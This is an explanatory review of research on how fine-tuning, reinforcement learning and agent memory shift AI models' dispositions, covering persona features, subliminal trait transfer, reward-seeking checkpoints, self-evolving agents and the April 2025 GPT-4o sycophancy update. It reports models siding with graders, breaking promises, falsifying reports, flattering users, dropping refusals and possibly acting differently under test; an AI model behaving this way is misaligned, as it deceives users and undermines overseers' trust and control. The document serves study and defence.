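Training a model on code could affect its views on politics if its coding and its views both depend on something inside the model that resembles a character. Wang and colleagues looked for something like this in activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Each set of activations is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to ideas people can recognise. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

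The researchers gave the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had risen. They tested each of the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations as the model runs. Ten features stood out. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active mainly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment.

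The explanation they propose runs as follows:

1. During pretraining, a model's first and largest round of training, it learns to continue text by many kinds of character, including villains and sarcastic narrators.
2. Fine-tuning on insecure code adjusts the weights so that insecure replies become more probable.
3. Strengthening the features of a malicious character is an effective way to do this, because such a character would plausibly write insecure code.
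4. The same features influence answers about money, medicine and politics, so those answers change too, although no training example mentioned them.

Some reasoning models referred to such characters in their written reasoning. For example, o3-mini mentioned a "bad boy" persona after it was rewarded for insecure code.

Work on other models supports this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features tied to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these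 features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions extracted early in pretraining still steer the finished model. Later training seems to strengthen or weaken such personas rather than create them from scratch.

If this is right, it helps explain why skill could survive a change in values. A model that knows which medicines are dangerous in combination can use that knowledge to warn a patient or to mislead one, and a stronger villain feature would affect which it does. Steering offers some support for this because it changes behaviour without any new training. But Wang and colleagues had to limit its strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%, so strong steering can also damage the quality of a model's answers. Different datasets also activated different mixtures of features and caused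 different kinds of bad behaviour, which a single villain feature wouldn't explain.

### Detecting the change from inside

Researchers at Anthropic developed a simpler method, persona vectors, which starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the calculation. An automated procedure collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and records the activations for both groups. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

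v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (3, 1) in sycophantic responses and (1, 1) in other responses. The sycophancy vector v is the difference, (2, 0). If fine-tuning moves the model's average on a fixed set of questions from (1.2, 1.0) to (1.8, 1.5), the model has moved 0.6 toward sycophancy. The rise of 0.5 in the second number doesn't count, because v's second number is zero. An engineer can also steer the model by adding αv to its activations, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

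A vector or feature of this kind could serve as a check on an adapted model. The best results on detection after training come from OpenAI's sparse autoencoder. Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the change in its toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The feature also gave some early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment test still returned 0%. Its activity also rose in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat, which had passed the same test.

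Prediction before training is less developed. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to individual questions would be afterwards. This could help a developer find where a model is fragile, but on its own it wouldn't be enough to determine whether a particular dataset is safe.

The conditions for Wang and colleagues' perfect separation were also favourable. They already knew what bad behaviour they were looking for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared models that differed only by a short fine-tuning. An unknown change in disposition after months of mixed updates would be harder to find. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models with persona vectors, reports traits for which the standard procedure couldn't extract a direction, though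 a vector from a related model could sometimes supply one. It also leaves open whether its findings survive fine-tuning. Monitoring depends on this, because it would apply a vector computed on the reference version to an updated version whose internal directions may have moved.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a developer can inspect training data thoroughly and still fail to prevent these changes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a critique of their work, describes how the researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquires the obsession, and when asked for its favourite animal it may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal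 learning.

Neither a reader nor a filter would find any mention of cats in the numbers, because the trait leaves a faint statistical pattern across many sequences and no single sequence has to contain anything suspicious. Ordinary text can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal wrote paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original text. Two of five preferences passed strongly to the student, two weakly and one not detectably, even though keyword filters and two automated judges screened the text.

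*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a direction in the model's activations, much like a persona vector. Steering a teacher along one direction while it wrote the data was enough to make students name cats about 20 times as often as an unaltered model. Removing a corresponding direction from the student eliminated nearly all of the effect. On this account, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers partly by shifting its own activations in the same direction, and that shift also affects what it says about animals.

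If this explanation is right, the effect should be weaker between models whose internal directions differ, and it often is. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass a trait between different models failed, though later researchers succeeded by using ordinary language instead of numbers. It also cites evidence that a trait passes less strongly when the teacher acquired it through fine-tuning than from an instruction. This matters for real systems because a teacher with a lasting bad disposition is more likely to have acquired it through training.

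Researchers also dispute whether the effect depends on a particular training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it comes from LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds small adjustable matrices to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those results depended on LoRA. If the critique is correct, developers who update all of a model's weights have less to worry about, but many companies that adapt someone else's model use LoRA.

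When a trait does pass from teacher to student, it may persist and be hard to test for. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, each student became the teacher of the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later generations. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a tester who asks only about the teacher's trait could miss the change.

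In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model without any text from a teacher. Another model judged the student's attempts by scoring them, and the student never saw anything the judge wrote. A trait could still pass from the judge to the student through how the judge ranked the attempts. A developer who inspected all the text in that training run would be reading the student's own work.

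These experiments measure how often a student displays a trait, so they can't show whether its skill changed. Training on sequences of random-looking numbers is unlikely to make a model much better at programming or biology, so a limit on capability growth would probably allow it. But a fondness for cats is harmless, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* leaves open whether traits relevant to safety pass through natural language in the same way. Kim and Choi mention earlier work in which a misaligned teacher's trait passed to a student that learned from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities. Subliminal learning therefore shows how a bad disposition could enter a model unnoticed, but there is less evidence about how much harm this has caused or would cause.

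### Siding with the grader

Training can also change a model's dispositions when nobody has put anything bad into the data. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work, and the score at best approximates what the developer wants. A model may come to base its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. This is difficult to see from outside because, as long as the grader rewards honesty, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same way as one that is committed to honesty.

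To test whether a model was reward-seeking, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what it believed. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader favored one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described what people and graders preferred but not how any AI system had responded, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If the copies then differed in the way their graders' supposed preferences did, the original model was to that extent reward-seeking.

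Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training. They began with trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and paired four authorities against each other: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the others. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorbed any new document more readily.

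The researchers then tested a more consequential choice. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, calculated here from the rounded rates. The log-odds of a rate R are ln(R / (1 − R)), and the researchers use them for coding style because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

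| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an honesty test under those conditions would have shown an improvement. In a second scenario, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

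This result has a clear weakness as evidence for the blind spot, though. The run was meant to raise capability, so skill and disposition changed together, and a strict growth limit might well have stopped the late checkpoint. The researchers also studied only one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have missed it, since Højmark and colleagues warn that they had to refine their documents extensively and that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

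They did find more reward-seeking in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one question of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so they had apparently learned something more general than a few tricks. Because the models had learned to cheat on these tests, their scores would not show how skilled they were.

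### Which traits spread during training

The o3 and Olmo results raise the question of why reward-seeking would grow in one training run and not in another. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want measurements that can test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. *Physics of RL*, which analyzes a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking could start very rare and still dominate by the end if training was diverse enough.

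A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to show why. Its developers used a method in which a model makes several attempts at a task and learns from how each attempt scored relative to the others. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts score better than the rest of their group by an average of Ā (in standardised units), then each round of training strengthens it by

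Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour therefore spreads quickly if it is already common and pays well.

Suppose a model has a trick that works in only one environment, where it uses the trick in 30% of attempts, and a habit of working out what the grader wants, which it shows in 3% of attempts in every environment. Both have an average advantage of 0.5. If the model trains only in the environment where the trick works, the trick gains 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 per round, in units of κη, and the habit gains 0.015. If the same number of attempts is spread evenly over 20 environments, the trick appears in only 1.5% of attempts and gains 0.0075, while the habit still gains 0.015, twice as much. Developers want varied environments because they make models more generally useful, but in this example the variety also makes the habit gain more than the trick.

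The Beam developers compared predictions of this kind with results from 318 training runs. They found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning predicts its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically during training. Adding the behaviour's advantage under the reward improved the predictions. The formula has a term for reward but none for skill, so a trait that earns reward will spread whether it makes the model better at its work or better at looking good to the grader.

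*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, comes closest to testing this because it tracks both performance and conduct. In four controlled environments, language models learned to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that scored well on an automatic metric, or to alter a score field they could access. In some cases the shortcut became more common while the normal performance score stayed the same, so a limit on capability growth would have accepted the change. In others the score improved, and the result would depend on how much growth the limit allowed. Some of the shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove. The environments were built to contain such shortcuts, so the study doesn't show how often they arise in commercial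 training. A steady performance score is also weaker evidence of unchanged skills than a steady result on a separate test, particularly for a model that has learned to exploit the metric.

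## Does ordinary use shift an AI system's behaviour without harmful data?

The models that turned malicious after fine-tuning had mostly learned from examples that researchers had made bad on purpose. A deployed agent usually changes because it saves notes about what worked, writes and reuses small programs, or, in some designs, trains on its own attempts. Developers also use ratings from users to train the next version of a model. None of this material has to be harmful, yet several research groups have found that agents became less safe as it built up. These experiments don't clearly show that a limit on capability growth would miss the problem, because most of the agents were changing to get better at their work. If they succeeded, the limit might have stopped them anyway.

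### Four ways an agent can change itself

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's changes to itself cause unintended harm. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps in which the scaffold uses the model).

A model can change itself by training on material it has produced. In a method called Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them. A computer runs the solutions to check them, and the model earns a reward for correct ones. Shao and colleagues tested models on standard sets of harmful requests before and after this training, and every model became less safe. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every 10 steps, safety declined gradually, although the self-made tasks contained nothing openly harmful.

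SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, chooses new training exercises based on its recent failures. Before this training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterwards it did neither. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that its rate of completed unsafe actions on a safety test rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

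The best-known result concerns memory. Shao and colleagues used a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the agent, which had no memory yet, the 160 requests of RedCode-Gen, a test set that asks for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them, which corresponds to 159 requests, and the attack success rate was 0.6%, or one request.
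2. They let the agent work on real software problems for three rounds. It summarised its attempts and distilled strategies from them.
3. They put these strategies into the agent's input and gave it the same 160 requests again. It now refused 54.4%, or 87 requests, and attack success rose to 20.6%, or 33 requests. In the other 40 cases it neither refused nor produced a successful attack.

The weights didn't change and the strategies came from ordinary software work, so text in the model's input had undone much of its tendency to refuse. This experiment alone doesn't rule out that any long addition to the input would have had the same effect, but a later study tested that explanation.

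In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each listed an agent's past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. A service agent whose memory linked refunds to good ratings offered refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. A medical agent with a history of successful reassurance told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. None of the seven models tested behaved unsafely without the histories, but the average rate of unsafe behaviour with them was 71.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible despite its strong capabilities. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the experiment measures how much a skewed memory can change behaviour, but not how often real use would produce such a memory.

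They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with one model and tested it on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then abruptly got worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating between rounds 50 and 60. Because the customers were artificial, the result illustrates how one incident could make an agent's behaviour worse but doesn't predict when that would happen in a real shop.

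The tool experiment is weaker evidence of drift. Eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair invited the agent to write a reusable tool, and the second made careless use of that tool dangerous. For example, an agent might write a program that unpacks archives and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. But there was no earlier version of the agent for comparison, and a missing security check may come from a lack of skill rather than drift.

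A related test separates skill from disposition better. The researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused 7.28% of the time, but 69.0% of the time when told to consider safety first. It could evidently recognise many of the dangers but usually didn't look for them unprompted. Not looking is a disposition, though the test doesn't show that it had changed.

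For workflow, Shao and colleagues used an automatic method that searches for the arrangement of steps with the best programming results. It started from a single step that wrote an answer. It ended with three independent attempts and a further step that chose among them. On RedCode-Gen, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although nothing in the new workflow looked dangerous. The choosing step preferred detailed answers, and a refusal contains little detail. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the system refused only when all three attempts did, the rate would be

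0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or 4.8%, close to the 5.6% observed. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, so the match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how a system's disposition could change sharply while the model inside it stayed exactly as it was.

These comparisons report safety results without the corresponding task scores for the same versions, so they can't establish that the changed agents would have stayed within a limit on capability growth. In the workflow case, they might well have exceeded it, because the search selected for programming performance. Such a limit is more likely to have missed the changes caused by the refund histories, since a few notes about refunds would hardly make a model better at mathematics or programming, but nobody tested this.

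### Memories of harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied memory in more detail. They had agents build up memories only from harmless tasks, such as finding information on a website or putting away household objects in a simulated home, and then gave them harmful tasks from separate test sets. They used seven models without changing the weights, and each agent retrieved the three most relevant memories at every step.

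The agent built its memory in one of two ways. In the first, it extracted general procedures from a fixed collection of past tasks, and the memory did not change after that. All seven models became less safe on all three test sets, with attack success rising by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. In the second, the agent kept adding lessons from its successes and failures as it worked. Unsafe behaviour rose sharply in the early steps and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level.

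One longer run took Qwen3-32B past 800 steps on web tasks. Attack success rose from about 52% to just over 55%, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a continuing decline in safety. The test set had 657 cases, so each rate has a standard error of about 2 points. A 3-point rise in one model is therefore weak evidence that safety keeps getting worse. The early jump is much better supported, because it appeared across models and in both environments.

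Zhao and colleagues also checked whether input length was responsible. They replaced the memories with an equal amount of extra text in the agent's instructions, without changing what the instructions required. The table gives attack success on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for web-browsing agents.

| Model | No memory | With memories of harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
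| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer instructions had almost no effect, so the content of the memories must account for most of the increase. In the household tests, longer instructions made two of the five models slightly safer than they were with no memory.

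However, some of the increase reflects skill. Annotators examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that some agents had previously failed only because they got the output format wrong. The memories taught them the format, and they could then complete the harmful task. This explained at most 17% of the changed responses in the browser tests, but 18% to 39% in the household tests. In the remaining cases, the memories supplied routines, such as steps for lighting a stove, that encouraged the agent to act when it should have declined.

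The study compares attack success before and after agents gained memories, but gives no matching scores for ordinary tasks. These memory systems are meant to make agents more successful, and the format cases suggest that they sometimes did. The study is strong evidence that harmless experience can worsen behaviour, but without scores for ordinary tasks it does not show whether a growth limit would have allowed the change.

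Memory can also affect a model that only gives advice. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) tested language models with personal details about the user in stored memory, using open-ended questions that have no correct answer. It reports that these details shifted the models' written reasoning by 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model, and that irrelevant additions had a distinguishable effect. A suite of tasks with correct answers would not cover such questions. But a change in reasoning isn't necessarily harmful, since good advice often should depend on who is asking.

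### Why harmless experience can have this effect

A stored success is evidence that an action once scored well. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that this evidence doesn't give the agent permission to use the action more widely. Suppose a service agent remembers 20 conversations. The eight that ended in a refund all received five stars, and the twelve that ended in an explanation averaged three. Refunding is then the obvious way to earn a high rating. The memory doesn't record what the refunds cost the shop or whether the customers were entitled to them, so the agent can follow its experience faithfully and still act against its owner's interests.

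Retrieved memories also compete with what the model learned in training. Refusals depend on tendencies stored in the model's weights, while a retrieved memory adds an example of continuing with a task to the model's input. Agents that complete only harmless tasks collect many such examples and hardly any of stopping. Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more memories at each step made agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless by itself. They also estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the output inside three Qwen models. The memories had a strong influence through most of the layers, whereas extra instructions of the same length lost influence in the later ones.

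Training on self-made tasks works differently because it changes the weights. A reward for correct programs gives the model no reason to preserve its refusals. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training may be shallow and easily eroded, but they offer this as a hypothesis. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, derive a formula that helps to explain how such erosion could happen. They consider a model that is already well adapted to its old tasks and takes a small training step towards new ones. Its loss on the old tasks, a measure of how badly it does them, then rises by approximately

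ΔL ≈ ½ η² gᵀHg

Here η is the size of the step, g is the direction in which the new tasks pull the weights, and H measures how sensitive the old tasks are to movement in each direction. Suppose a model has two weights, and the old tasks have a sensitivity of 4 to the first and 0 to the second. With η = 0.1, a pull of (1, 3) raises the loss on the old tasks by ½ × 0.01 × 4 × 1² = 0.02. A pull of (3, 1) is just as strong, but it raises that loss by ½ × 0.01 × 4 × 3² = 0.18, nine times as much. The damage depends on how far the new training moves the weights that the old behaviour relies on.

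Yu and colleagues apply this to skills, but the derivation doesn't require the old task to be a skill. The old task could also be refusing harmful requests.

### Experiments that also measured skill

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested skill and safety together. The researchers built a personal assistant for a fictional user, with email, calendar, medical and financial records, and let it revise its own instructions, memory handling or tools. The assistant first worked through ordinary tasks and learned from feedback. The researchers then stopped it from changing itself and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely. They gave the same tasks to a copy of the original assistant that had never changed itself.

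Three models and three things to revise made nine combinations, which were covered in 720 tests. The changed assistants completed 47.2% of the tasks, and the unchanged ones completed 35.7%. The changed assistants also failed on safety in 316 tests, while the unchanged ones never did. One assistant built a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked to, so later tasks exposed them by default. Others turned an instruction that suited one task into a rule for all future tasks, and the rule then overrode a safety instruction.

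The method partly explains the contrast between 316 failures and none. Das and colleagues chose tests that the unchanged assistant handled safely, then rewrote them up to five times, looking for versions that the changed one failed. Across all the versions they tried, the changed assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones in 833 (24%). This is a fairer comparison, though the search probably still inflated the gap. In 242 cases only the unchanged assistant failed, so learning from experience sometimes prevented harm.

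A strict limit on skill growth would have stopped most of these assistants. In the eight combinations that improved, completion rose by 14.5 percentage points on average. But the smallest gain was 2.5 points, or two more tasks out of 80, and that assistant would have passed a 3-point limit. So would Kimi K2.5 after revising its tools, since its completion fell by 12.5 points because the new tools were of little use outside the tasks that had prompted them. Every combination had a safety failure rate of at least 18.8%. These two assistants therefore fit the pattern of harmful drift that a capability limit misses, although the one that lost skill is weaker evidence. With only 80 tests per combination, chance could have moved either score by several points.

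In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures, called skills, for later use. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends a project's private settings to a team server and wants it saved as the standard setup. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent writes a script that leaks the settings. Learning raised success on benign tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations of agents and learning methods they tested, and raised compliance with malicious tasks in 17.

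Success on benign tasks therefore failed to rise in six combinations, and harm failed to rise in only four, so in at least two combinations harm rose while success on benign tasks did not. Those combinations would have passed a limit based on these benign tasks. But half of the tasks these agents learned from were malicious by design, so this is stronger evidence about agents in contact with attackers than about ordinary use.

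Agents that modify themselves don't always become more capable. Yu and colleagues found that agents which adapted to new tasks became worse at old ones, whether they changed their workflow, saved skills, weights or memory. In one experiment, a workflow that GPT-5.1 had revised for complex customer-service tasks solved 41.8% of simple ones. When the revisions had to preserve key features of the original workflow, it solved 52.8%. The study didn't measure safety, so its results are not examples of harmful drift that a capability limit would miss. But they weaken the assumption that an agent which modifies itself will soon reach a limit on capability growth. If the limit relied on tests of old tasks, an agent's score could fall while it became better at new ones, and the limit would allow further changes.

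### What repairs recover

Memory has the advantage that a developer can delete it. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gave models a memory constructed to resemble the result of earlier use, including misleading entries. The models gave far fewer unsafe responses when they answered the same questions without it. Deletion also removes anything useful the agent has learned, so researchers have looked for less drastic repairs.

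When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Safety training after Absolute-Zero raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, and a safety instruction in the revised workflow reduced the attack success rate from 83.1% to 77.5%. Zhao and colleagues had more success with memories of refusing harmful tasks, which largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour. However, the agents also began to refuse harmless requests and succeeded less often at ordinary work.

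Mao and colleagues' method, SafeEvolve, checks saved skills individually. One model looks for unsafe steps in each new skill, and another may delete or narrow those steps but can't add anything. The system then favours skills with a good record and a low risk score, and retires those that contribute to harm. In new sessions, harmful behaviour fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. Success on benign tasks changed by less than half a point while the agent was learning, but it fell in the new sessions because the method had removed some useful steps. A version that also tests each repair on benign tasks kept that loss to 1.3 points and still reduced harm by 16 points.

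Das and colleagues instead monitored the written reasoning of the assistants that used Kimi K2.5. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs from revised instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from revised tools. When the flaw was in a tool, the reasoning could look harmless until the assistant used the tool.

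### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case from a real product involves sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company had expected a fairly subtle change, but the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

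OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

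Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.63. If its weight falls to 60%, the honest answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favours flattery. This can happen without any rating being malicious or even mistaken. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The company also saw cases in which a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

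The update had passed more tests than a limit on capability growth would require. OpenAI's standard evaluations covered mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and on sensitive subjects such as suicide. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' concerns and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

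By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when it had only indirect measurements or testers' judgement as evidence. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce small updates more openly. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and thought a full solution would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

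This case comes close to meeting the standard for a blind spot. OpenAI replaced one model with another and itself judged the change in behaviour harmful, while the evaluations of skill showed no problem. But OpenAI published no scores for the two versions. The good results could reflect either unchanged skill or a gain that a strict limit would have blocked, so it isn't certain that the update would have passed. The case also complicates the proposal to add behavioural tests, because OpenAI already had some. Those tests measured other behaviour, and where human testers sensed a problem, the company gave more weight to its quantitative results.

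Before the rollback, OpenAI tried to reduce the sycophancy quickly, without further training, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model before a conversation begins. The company didn't report how much this helped. The edit was meant to improve the model's persona, so it is not a case of harmful drift, but a careless edit to the system prompt could make the persona worse.

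## If capability is capped, does a change in disposition matter?

Someone who favours capability limits can accept that training and ordinary use sometimes make an AI system behave worse, and still think the limits are enough. The limits exist to prevent a catastrophe, and a system that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever it is inclined to do. Some arithmetic makes the argument more precise. Suppose a system has n opportunities to do a certain kind of harm. It tries with probability p each time, an attempt succeeds with probability s, and each success does harm h. The expected harm is

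E = n · p · s · h

Drift changes p, the probability that a system attempts harm when it has the opportunity, while a capability limit holds down s, the probability that an attempt succeeds. If s is zero, the expected harm E is zero even for a system that tries at every opportunity. If s is 0.5, a rise in p from 0.001 to 0.01 makes E ten times greater, and the limit doesn't prevent that increase. The argument therefore depends on how close to zero the limit keeps s, and for which harms.

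### The case for relying on the limit

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would keep AI systems from becoming capable of causing a catastrophe, while letting people go on using current systems despite their known faults. They propose this because they don't expect developers to learn how to make AI systems trustworthy before superintelligence arrives. They think humanity could probably survive catastrophes that people might cause using AI, such as wars or attacks with new biological weapons, but could not undo a takeover by far more capable systems. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If they are right, good behaviour in today's tests is weak evidence about future systems, and a limit that doesn't depend on that behaviour is safer.

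Anthropic uses a related argument about models it already runs, as its policy anticipated. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without detection. Later claims concern what the models are inclined to do, so Anthropic doesn't rely on inability alone.

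*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the evaluation group METR, separates the same elements. It sorts evidence about AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI into means, motive and opportunity. METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going against attempts to find and stop it. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but didn't have the means to make it highly robust. The agents' limited capability therefore capped the danger, even though METR couldn't rule out a motive.

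Skill is also easier to test than motive. When testers push a model as far as it will go, each success is firm evidence of a skill. Pushing harder doesn't help as much with motive, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a problem, since the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

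This advantage is smaller than it appears, because a capability limit needs an upper bound on skill, and a model's successes establish only a lower bound. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR couldn't use the tasks to set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed other evidence to reach that view, such as past trends and information from Anthropic. A growth test has the same problem when its tasks become too easy. If the reference version already passes 97% of the tasks, no later version can gain more than 3 percentage points, so a rule that permits a 3-point gain would accept any later version.

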